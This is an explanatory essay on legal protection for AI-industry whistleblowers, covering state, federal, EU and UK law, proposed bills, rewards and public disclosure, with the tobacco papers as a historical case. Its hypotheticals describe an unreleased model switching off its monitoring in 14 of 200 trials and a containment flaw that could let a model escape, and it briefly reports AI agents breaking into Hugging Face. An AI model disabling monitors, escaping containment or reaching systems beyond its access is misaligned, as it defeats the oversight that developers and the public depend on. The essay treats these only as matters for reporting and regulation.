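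The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Marta fears the last of these, but she would still have to explain how an escape could cause that much harm. The statute doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

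SB 53 also protects few people. A "covered employee" must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the law excludes contractors and an engineer who notices a danger outside her own job. Marta could argue that she manages the risk by building secure test environments. The company could answer that her job is to build software and that managing risk is up to the safety team.

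SB 53 is stronger on contracts. It bars a developer from adopting or entering into a contract that prevents covered employees from making these reports, so such a clause is unlawful from the day the employee signs it. The ban does not cover clauses that stop employees from talking to journalists or the public.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for dealing with safety concerns, so the statute is stricter for warnings this serious. If the developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for an early injunction and recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

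SB 53 extends what the general law protects, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Marta's company had promised in its framework to repair containment flaws before testing continued, testing without those repairs would probably break state law. The general law would then protect her report even if she were not a covered employee. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks to reduce their legal exposure.

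Nobody appears to have brought a public retaliation case under SB 53 yet.

### New York and Europe

New York already protects warnings of danger in every industry. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has covered an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. The law has no threshold of 50 victims, covers former employees and many independent contractors, and allows reports to federal agencies. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, as Marta has done, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger.

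Marta probably has no claim under section 740 because she works in San Francisco, but she would have a good one if she worked in her company's New York office and found the same flaw.

In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and subcontractors' staff, as well as employees. If an employee reports a breach and then suffers some harm at work, the employer must show that it acted for another reason.

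The directive protects warnings of danger only when they concern a breach of EU rules. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious containment flaw may well be a breach. An employee in Paris could report the flaw to the EU's AI Office, which opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the legal protection began. No figures on the tool's use appear to be public. The directive wouldn't help Marta, who works in California and told an American agency.

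Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but Britain has protected reports of danger to health or safety since 1999, whether or not the danger involves a crime. British law also voids any agreement that would prevent a protected report.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

Chuck Grassley introduced the ten-page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

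The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays these workers, so a hospital or bank that uses AI would have the same duties as OpenAI. The definition of AI is also broad, but it excludes ordinary products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

**What they may report.** There are three categories:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
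- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system

In each case a reasonable belief is enough. Marta would rely on the second category. The third covers a *person* acquiring the technology, which does not obviously include a model escaping by itself. However, a security flaw that lets a model escape might also let someone steal it.

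The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so a court could look to decades of earlier cases. In one, *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had lost her job after warning that staff shortages put the public at risk, and she eventually got it back.

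Marta would do fairly well under these legal standards because she can point to one flaw and one model, and the tests are already running. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade describes a far worse harm, but it probably wouldn't qualify unless it identified a particular system and a plausible route to the disaster. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. This is consistent with Sayidali and colleagues' point that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak, since a danger can be specific without being catastrophic.

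**Who may receive a report.** Marta could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists or private testing groups such as METR.

Marta might not be protected even if she reports a containment flaw to a federal agency. The obvious one to tell is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models. But CAISI belongs to an institute that describes itself as non-regulatory, so her employer might argue that it is not a "regulatory agency". She would be safer sending the same letter to a member of Congress.

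The bill bars employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing whistleblowers, or otherwise discriminating against them in the terms of employment "or post-employment". If OpenAI excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had written to Congress, she could argue that "post-employment" covers her.

The report must be a "lawful act", which may be a problem if it reveals a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected *violation of law*. If Marta reports a danger that breaks no law and her report contains a trade secret, the company could argue that she acted unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might well reject that argument, because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could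 remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

Marta would first complain to the Department of Labor. If it had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill's rules of proof come from an aviation safety law and favour the employee in a close case, in the same way as California's general law.

The bill bars a lawsuit filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the key facts. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, summarise the deadline as whichever date comes later. But under the bill's literal wording, passing either date ends the claim, so an employee who knows why she lost her job would have three years to sue.

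An employee's most urgent deadline would be the 90 days she has to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The AWPA doesn't state this deadline, but it adopts the procedures of the aviation law, which does. An employee who relied on the three-year limit might discover in her fourth month that she was too late to file.

Cases can also be slow. In 2012, UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, an analyst who had complained of pressure to skew his research. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same rules of proof, and won before a jury. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and Murray then won in the Supreme Court, but the appeals court threw out the verdict again in 2025.

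An employee who wins her case gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. The Department of Labor or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

**The bar on waivers.** No contract or company policy can waive or alter these rights, and an employer can't force the employee into arbitration before she seeks relief. On its face, this would stop a company from using a release like OpenAI's to extinguish a whistleblower's claim, or from defending a dismissal by arguing that a protected report broke an NDA. But it doesn't forbid NDAs that appear to ban such reports.

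### The defence-bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers often attach small measures to this bill to get them passed, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors, but the AWPA already covers them.

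Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act the same month. In *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, employers' lawyers at Fisher Phillips advise employers to consider more than the dispute over state laws, including matters such as how they treat workers who raise AI concerns. The draft's whistleblower section copies much of the AWPA, including its procedure, remedies and bar on waivers, but differs in what an employee may report.

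*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House, 2026) defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law and drops the category for security lapses. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which refers to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

A court could decide that this cross-reference gives private AI staff the same right to report dangers that federal employees have, or that those paragraphs describe only what civil servants do. Under the first reading, Marta would be better off than under the AWPA, because she wouldn't have to show that her managers had responded badly. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, favours the second reading. It describes the section as protection for reporting "a violation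 of federal AI law" and doesn't mention danger. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

The draft would also give employees more violations to report. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California does, so breaking a promise in the framework about containment would violate federal law.

The federal draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This might weaken protections for some Californians, although the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the same office presents the draft as raising the leading state protections to a national standard. California's general whistleblower law and New York's section 740 would remain enforceable because the draft exempts laws of general applicability. SB 53 is much more vulnerable. California could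 argue that SB 53's ban on retaliation regulates employment rather than model development, but if that argument failed, staff would lose the anonymous channel the law requires, and the federal draft contains no replacement.

| Law or proposal | In force? | Does it protect Marta? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No | Her company is private and she isn't reporting fraud |
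| Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 | Yes | No | They cover securities violations reported to the SEC |
| California's general law | Yes | Possibly | Whether she reasonably believes that the company broke a law, such as SB 53 |
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Possibly | Whether her job counts, and how much harm an escape could do |
| New York, section 740 | Widened in January 2022 | No | She works in California |
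| EU directive and AI Act | Since August 2026 | No | She works outside the EU and told an American agency |
| AWPA | No | Probably | Whether her managers responded appropriately, and whether the agency is a regulator |
| Defence-bill amendment | No | Probably | The same questions as the AWPA |
| Great American AI Act | No | Unclear | Whether the cross-reference brings in the danger standard |

Marta therefore can't be sure of protection under any law now in force.

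### Where the bills stand

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the legislative process starts over.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | What happens on 3 January |
|---|---|---|
| AWPA (S. 1792 and H.R. 3460) | Introduced in May 2025, not passed | Lapses |
| Defence-bill amendment | Proposed in June 2026, with no sign of adoption | Lapses unless the final defence act includes it |
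| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | No bill to lapse, and the sponsors can reuse it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Lapses |

The Senate's armed services committee sent its version of the defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full chamber on 15 June. Senators were still filing amendments in mid-July, according to the Congressional Record. Filing an amendment only makes it available for a vote.

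Many observers expected the Great American AI Act to fail because parts of the industry and members of Congress opposed it, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July its sponsors moved some of the contents into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The requirements listed in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) include audits and incident reports but not whistleblower protection, so the sponsors may have dropped that protection.

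The FRONTIER Act could still help people like Marta indirectly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If federal law required secure test environments, an employee who reported an insecure one would be reporting a violation, so even a whistleblower law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would protect her.

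By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The change in majority may matter less for the AWPA than for most AI bills, because it has sponsors from both parties.

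### The gaps that AIWI and CARMA found

Gitau and colleagues work at the whistleblower group AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the AWPA, preferably with changes. They consider its reasonable-belief test, protection for internal reports and rules of proof among its strengths.

Their most important criticism is of the condition "failure to appropriately respond", which the law for federal employees doesn't have. Under the AWPA, Marta might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. Her managers logged the flaw, and they could call that an appropriate response. Since she needs only a reasonable belief, the condition may be less of a burden than Gitau and colleagues fear. But deleting it still seems clearly right, because it would turn a case about her dismissal into a long argument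 about how good the company's safety work was, and the company would have most of the documents.

Gitau and colleagues also want to cover people whom the company doesn't pay. A researcher at an outside testing group may work on an unreleased model under an agreement between her employer and the developer. If she reports that the developer misrepresented her results, the developer can't dismiss her, but it can end her group's access or press the group to remove her. Their proposal would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, including testers at METR, and would extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence that person's work. It would also need a rule to distinguish retaliation from an ordinary decision to stop working with a tester, because developers don't owe every outside group permanent access.

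They argue that courts haven't settled whether "back pay" includes unvested shares. They cite figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, and warn that the present remedy might cover only 20% to 30% of an employee's real loss. That is too pessimistic for a typical year's pay. If a court excluded equity but doubled the rest, the engineer would recover between 86% and 112% of what she would have earned. The estimate is much more realistic for someone with a large unvested grant. Suppose half of her pay is equity, and she loses a year's salary and unvested shares worth $2 million. Doubling the salary gives her $557,000, or about a quarter of her loss. She might recover some of the rest as compensatory damages, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to report.

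The AWPA also leaves a gap around contracts. It helps an employee once she has reported, but she may never report if she believes her NDA forbids it. Gitau and colleagues would copy Rule 21F-17 and make it illegal to impose a clause that an employee could reasonably read as banning a protected report. Companies could comply just by adding a plain sentence to their contracts. This change would probably help more people than any other proposed change, because it would also reach employees who never consult a lawyer.

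The gap with the tightest deadline affects workers on visas. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States, but she would have to wait 180 days to take an AWPA claim to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years while her complaint is pending, with renewals if it takes longer. To qualify, she would need credible documentary evidence that retaliation had caused her status to lapse or was about to.

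Their other proposals include:

- protecting reports that a company has broken a state AI law
- protecting people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal
- presuming retaliation when punishment follows within 90 days of a report, as California does
- allowing early court orders that keep an employee in her job
- fining a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation
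- making deliberate retaliation a crime
- protecting some disclosures to the public when other routes have failed

Under the aviation law's procedure, the Department of Labor can already order a company to reinstate an employee once investigators find reasonable cause, which reduces the need for early court orders. However, courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the department's reinstatement orders before the case ends.

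The criminal penalty needs more work. Gitau and colleagues propose up to one year in prison for ordinary retaliation and up to five years if the employee had reported a substantial and specific danger. But the bill's main purpose is to protect such reports, so the "aggravated" offence would cover its central case. A manager who could face five years in prison might keep an employee who does poor work rather than risk a jury doubting his motive for the firing.

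### Objections from employers and others

Employers' most obvious worry is trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law with no limits could let a disgruntled employee hand valuable methods to a competitor. They think the AWPA avoids this because it protects reports about danger only when they are made to the government or to someone inside the company. This deals well with the risk from competitors, but an agency can still leak or be hacked, so a careful employee would leave out technical details the agency didn't need.

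A second objection is that the AWPA covers far more than frontier AI. It protects reports of any federal violation committed while using AI, and nearly every employer now uses AI. The law would protect a clerk who reports that her firm's chatbot sent unlawful debt notices. She probably deserves protection, but small firms could fairly complain that Congress had created a general whistleblower law in the name of preventing AI disasters. Congress could keep the broad coverage for lawbreaking and limit the danger category to companies that develop advanced models.

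Employers could also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. Engineers find flaws every day and disagree about which ones matter, and any engineer might claim protection after a bad performance review. The cases about federal employees limit the phrase's meaning somewhat, and an employer that documents its reasons can still win. But the employer's burden of proof is deliberately heavy, so some companies would probably pay to settle weak claims.

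Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025 that the industry had barely opposed the bill in public. They argued that the bill puts little burden on companies, because they only have to avoid punishing people.

A coalition of whistleblower groups supported the AWPA but opposed overriding state law in a December 2025 letter that Gitau and colleagues link to. Their concern applies directly to the Great American AI Act, which could override California's existing danger standard even though courts may decide that the Act contains no such standard itself.

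### Whether to pay for warnings

None of these bills offers a reward. Under Dodd-Frank, a person whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each, although a few very large awards raise that average.

The case for rewards in AI is that insiders can lose a lot by reporting. Even if an employee wins after years of litigation, the AWPA's remedies can at best return her to roughly where she would have been. They don't compensate her for lost friendships or a reputation as a troublemaker. A reward could make reporting worth the risk for someone with a mortgage and most of her savings in the company's shares. Employees in American health care, where rewards are available, exposed a much larger share of frauds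 than employees elsewhere did.

But the Dodd-Frank method doesn't work for dangers that are legal. If Marta's company has broken no law, it pays no penalty, so she can't receive a 30% share. Rewards would therefore encourage reports of lawbreaking, which existing law already protects best, but not warnings about legal dangers, which most need support.

New legal duties would, in some cases, create fines from which whistleblower rewards could be paid. The Great American AI Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches of its safety rules. If a company ignored its own containment policy for 60 days and paid the maximum, a reward on the Dodd-Frank scale of 10 to 30 percent would be between $6 million and $18 million. For dangers that remained legal, Congress could create a fund that paid a fixed sum when an agency confirmed that a report had led to an important repair. The agency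 would need enough expertise to judge this, and it might be reluctant to confirm a danger it had overlooked.

Rewards could also make a warning less convincing. People took Coxon more seriously because he had given up his Anthropic equity, and a company could easily say that a witness who expected $18 million was motivated by money. An agency can check her documents, which the public can't do if it hears only her account. Rewards therefore suit confidential reports to an agency that can verify them, but would be a poor way to encourage public warnings.

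### What early cases would show

The first useful figures may come from California. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the warnings received from covered employees. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since it could mean the companies were safe, staff didn't know about the law, or they were afraid to use it. Twenty warnings from one company and none from a similar rival would be more informative, but the published totals may not be broken down by company.

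Court cases would test the definitions. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints. Gitau and colleagues explain that many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress had to amend the law in 2010, eight years after passing it. If courts dismiss the first SB 53 claims because the employees were contractors or held jobs the law doesn't cover, legislators should widen the definition faster than Congress did.

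A case like Marta's would be the best test of the danger standard, because nothing had gone wrong when she spoke. Judges might accept a well-documented flaw as a specific danger, or they might treat any escape that hasn't happened as speculation. Under the second reading, the law would protect employees only after the harm they tried to prevent had occurred. If Congress passes the AWPA unchanged, another early case would show whether a company can defeat a claim by producing a meeting note and a bug-tracker ticket.

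It would also help to know how long employees wait for a result, and whether those who win return to work. Reinstatement after five years does little for an AI company employee, because the models they worked on, and perhaps their whole team, will have been replaced.

Enforcing SB 53 against unlawful contracts could produce evidence faster than waiting for a dismissed employee who is willing to sue. California's attorney general could ask every large developer for its current employment and exit agreements and check them against the law. If several contained unlawful clauses, that would be good evidence that a ban on such clauses needs active enforcement.

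## Who may be told, and what makes a warning checkable

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who reports a danger to a regulator or a member of Congress, but not one who tells a newspaper or a testing group. A report to a regulator works if the regulator makes the company fix the problem, even if scientists and voters never hear about it. But a country deciding how fast companies may develop AI needs evidence that people outside the company and the agency can examine.

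### Four places to take the same finding

Lena, the hypothetical safety tester, watched an unreleased model switch off its monitoring in 14 of 200 trials. Who she tells affects who can check that number and whether anyone else will see it.

| Recipient | Can it check the count? | What can it do? | What might leak? | Can the evidence be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her company | Yes, it has the model and the logs | Repair the monitoring or delay the release | Very little | Only if managers agree |
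| A government body | Only with access and technical staff | Investigate, fine or order changes, if it has the power | Anything the agency stores | Often not, because of secrecy laws |
| An outside assessor | Yes, if the company provides the model | Advise the company and criticise it | Anything its staff see | Usually on terms agreed with the company |
| The public | Not before the model's release | Put pressure on companies and lawmakers | Everything she posts | It already has been |

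The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority. California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't get them through a records request. These rules protect whistleblowers' identities and make companies more willing to share information, but they also mean that Lena's count could stay in a government file for years.

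Congress is an exception. In 1994 Representative Henry Waxman received an anonymous shipment of a tobacco company's internal papers and read some of them into the Congressional Record, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996). The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber, so a member could publish evidence that an employee sends. But the member would decide whether to publish it, and might not check the document or remove a dangerous detail first.

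Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms. In some cases they accept a narrower audience, such as an agency or a certified auditor. Their argument is stronger for released products than for a model that only its developer can run.

A confidential tip can also be useful without being evidence itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check that others are obeying limits on AI development, including a non-public whistleblower programme. Such a programme would be relatively simple to set up, but its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If an engineer reported a secret training run, inspectors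 could compare the data centre's power use with what its owner had declared instead of relying on the engineer's word, though the public would still have to trust the inspectors.

### When the law protects going public

European and British law protect some employees who take a concern to the public. Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive, in the European Union's *Public Disclosures* chapter, sets out three situations in which they are protected:

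- They reported to a public authority, with or without telling their employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

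Meeting one of these conditions is enough. The directive's text joins the first two with "or", although a European Parliament summary uses "and", which would make the protection much narrower. The summary also gives a deadline of about three months for following up a report, which an authority can extend to six in justified cases.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) aims to enforce EU law, and informing scientists is at best a side effect. Its preamble describes whistleblowers' reports and public disclosures as a source of information for detecting and prosecuting breaches.

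The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) traces British whistleblowing law to scandals and disasters in the 1980s and 1990s in which staff had often known of serious problems but feared the consequences of speaking. The UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996) protects a wider disclosure, such as one to a newspaper, if the worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and that disclosing it is in the public interest, isn't seeking personal gain, and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or an official regulator, or reasonably expect to be punished for telling them. If no regulator covers the problem, a reasonable fear that her employer will destroy the evidence also meets this last condition.

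A worker can skip those steps if the failure is "exceptionally serious", though a tribunal would still ask whether she chose a reasonable recipient. A disclosure to a university laboratory would be easier to defend than a post on X. The danger can be in another country, so a Google DeepMind employee in London could warn about a model running in an American data centre. But a worker loses this protection if making the disclosure is a crime, for example under official secrecy law.

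No general federal law gives private-sector employees in the United States a similar right. Gitau and colleagues, of AIWI and CARMA, propose adding one to the AWPA. It would protect a public disclosure if the employee has reported internally or externally and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The proposal excludes classified information.

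Federal employees already have a version of the right to go directly to the public, although such a right has been called unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was removing marshals from some overnight flights.

The table compares the three models, assuming that Lena's beliefs are reasonable and, for the EU, that the danger involves a breach of EU law.

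| What Lena did before going public | EU directive | UK law | AIWI and CARMA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told her manager, who did nothing for four months | Not enough | Enough, if going public was reasonable | Probably enough |
| Told the responsible authority, which did nothing for six months | Enough | Enough, if going public was reasonable | Enough |
| Nothing, because she expected her employer to punish her | Enough only if telling an authority carried the same risk | Enough, if going public was reasonable | Enough |
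| Nothing, because she thought a disaster was imminent | Enough | Probably enough | Enough |

The American proposal is the most permissive because an employee could go public after reporting only to her own manager. The EU's requirement to report to an authority first seems better where a competent one exists, since it gives the authority a chance to act before secrets become public. It makes less sense where no agency has both the power and the expertise to deal with the report, as is still largely the case in the United States. The American proposal should exclude dangerous technical details even if they are unclassified, such as a working method for making a pathogen more infectious.

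All three models leave the employee to guess how a court will later judge her. "Reasonable" is a sensible standard for a judge reviewing the facts afterwards, but it doesn't reassure someone deciding whether to risk her career. The British test also requires information showing that safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of law, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. That could exclude a warning about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Lena could reply that people facing a 10% risk of death are already in danger, and she would probably have the better argument.

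### Secrets, attackers and dangerous details

Nobody can take back a public disclosure, so defenders of confidentiality can fairly ask insiders to leave out trade secrets. But the secret is sometimes hard to separate from the danger. Jeffrey Wigand, the former research chief of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, testified that the company had put coumarin, a substance found in some rat poisons, into its pipe tobacco over his objections. Recipes are often trade secrets, but here the ingredient was the alleged hazard. AI companies face the same overlap when a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, since the design is commercially valuable and may also be the safety problem.

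Employees can often describe a new design's effects without explaining how it works. They could report, for example, that monitors missed 30% of harmful actions under the new design and 5% under the old one. Rivals would learn that a trade-off exists, which might be useful to them, but they couldn't copy the model.

Redaction works less well when either the company or the employee controls it. A company can black out an embarrassing sentence and call it a security measure, while an employee may leave in a detail whose value she doesn't recognise. An independent editor with technical training could make the deletions and publish a reason for each, such as "names a person" or "would help an attacker", so that readers know what kind of material is missing.

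The standard practice in computer security is to delay publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Lena's company could have a similar period to repair its monitoring. But a fixed deadline works badly for some AI dangers. If someone finds a way to strip the safeguards from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, its developer can't recall those copies, and the method will be just as dangerous after the deadline. In that case it would be better to publish that the problem exists and how serious it is, and give the details only to people who can prepare defences.

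Delay can also make a warning come too late, because the company might release the model on day 60 or lawmakers might vote on day 80. A sensible rule would bring the deadline forward when a release is approaching.

Lena can prove later that she didn't alter her evidence while she waited. She runs the file through a program that produces a short string of characters, called a cryptographic hash, and publishes the string. Anyone who later gets the file can run the same program, and if even one digit has changed, the strings won't match. The file should contain some random text as well as the result. Otherwise an outsider could discover the result by trying every count from 0 to 200 until one matched. The hash proves that the file existed when she published the string, but the file could have been false from the start.

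### What a sceptic could check

If Lena posts only that the model switches off its monitoring, readers have to decide whether to trust her. Each further piece of evidence removes a different doubt.

A test report gives a date, a method and the names of others who were there. The raw logs let scientists repeat the analysis, which might show that in five of the 14 cases the monitor had crashed by itself. Notes that a colleague kept separately make it much less likely that Lena invented the result. Accounts from two colleagues who heard about it from her add almost no evidence, because all three accounts come from one observation.

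Scientists with access to the model can rerun the test, but they need enough access to run it many times. If the true failure rate is 7%, as Lena's figures suggest, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 0.93^*n*.

| Trials the company allows | Chance that an assessor sees no failures |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 42 | 5% |
| 200 | Less than one in a million |

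An assessor who ran 20 trials and saw no failures could honestly report that, but the result would hardly count against Lena. The company would also have to supply the same model version and test set-up. Bommasani and colleagues want outside evaluations to include how much time and access the testers had, who paid them, and what they were free to disclose. Without those facts, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result came from an inadequate test.

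Leaked documents are also harder to trust now that anyone can use AI to write a convincing fake memo. A company can confirm that a document is real, but it has little reason to. In the tobacco case, Brown & Williamson did so by accident.

### Wigand and the Brown & Williamson papers

On 12 May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts", after a cartoon character who promotes smoking to children. Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* traces the papers to Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. The firm had hired him to find documents that could hurt the company in court, and he kept copies.

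Glantz put the box in the university library, mainly because his office was too small. Brown & Williamson learned of this in January 1995. Its lawyer visited the library, declared the papers stolen and demanded them back. Glantz told Weiner that this "resolved any questions we had about the authenticity of the materials". The company also asked for a list of everyone who had read the papers, sent investigators to watch the reading room, and sued. On 29 June the California Supreme Court refused to block publication, and the library began putting the papers online within a day.

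Three weeks later, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published five articles by Glantz and his colleagues. Weiner reports that the journal had used eight reviewers instead of its usual three. The researchers also had documents that were not in the box. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) lists material from an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco, the parent company. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) used this material to trace what employees of the two companies wrote about nicotine from 1962 to 1984.

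The box was a biased sample, because Williams's job had been to find the most damaging pages among millions. Critics could reasonably have wondered what the other pages contained. Researchers could check after a legal settlement in Minnesota released about 33 million pages from across the industry.

Wigand is probably the better-known whistleblower, but his testimony came later. Brown & Williamson had fired him in 1993, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. In November 1995, CBS dropped a *60 Minutes* interview with him because it feared a lawsuit for interfering with that agreement, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Quashing 60 Minutes tobacco subpoenas upheld*. CBS itself had signed nothing with Brown & Williamson. The producer had planned to spend at least another month looking for witnesses or documents to support Wigand's account when the network's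 top lawyer stopped him, according to American Journalism Review. The agreement therefore made it harder to check the story as well as to broadcast it.

The company then sued Wigand for revealing "competitively sensitive" information, The Roanoke Times reported. He testified that month for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, despite a Kentucky court order protecting the company's trade secrets, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995) reports that the Mississippi judge sealed his testimony. State lawyers had the testimony, but the public got it about two months later only because someone leaked it to the Wall Street Journal. CBS broadcast the interview soon afterwards.

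Wigand testified that the company's former chairman had lied to Congress about nicotine and that a company lawyer had removed 12 pages from the minutes of a research meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports that the company's lawyers responded by attacking his character, accusing him of shoplifting and spousal abuse and calling his life "a pattern of lies". His lawyer said that his accusers had withdrawn the allegations. Such attacks would have been useless against the papers, because the meaning of a 1963 memo doesn't depend on the honesty of the person who copied it.

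But unlike the papers, Wigand could answer questions, describe what executives had said in conversation, and cover years that the nicotine documents did not reach. In response, the company's lawyer partly confirmed his testimony, admitting that the company had once used coumarin but insisting that the use was safe. After the broadcast, Senator Lautenberg took up his account in Congress in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*. Wigand's account was easier to believe because reporters and scientists had already published the papers.

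Doctors had accepted for decades that smoking kills. The papers added proof of what the companies had known, and President Clinton later said that published summaries of the papers had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug. His administration announced that proposal in August 1995, 15 months after the box arrived. In 1998 the largest manufacturers signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that it cost the manufacturers $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But the Supreme Court struck down the nicotine rule in 2000, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration clear authority over tobacco until 2009.

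Publication also needed institutions willing to take a risk. More than two dozen publishers rejected Glantz's book about the papers before the University of California Press accepted it. One small publisher told Weiner that ten lawyers in a row had warned it to expect a lawsuit, which it might have won but could not have afforded.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook files

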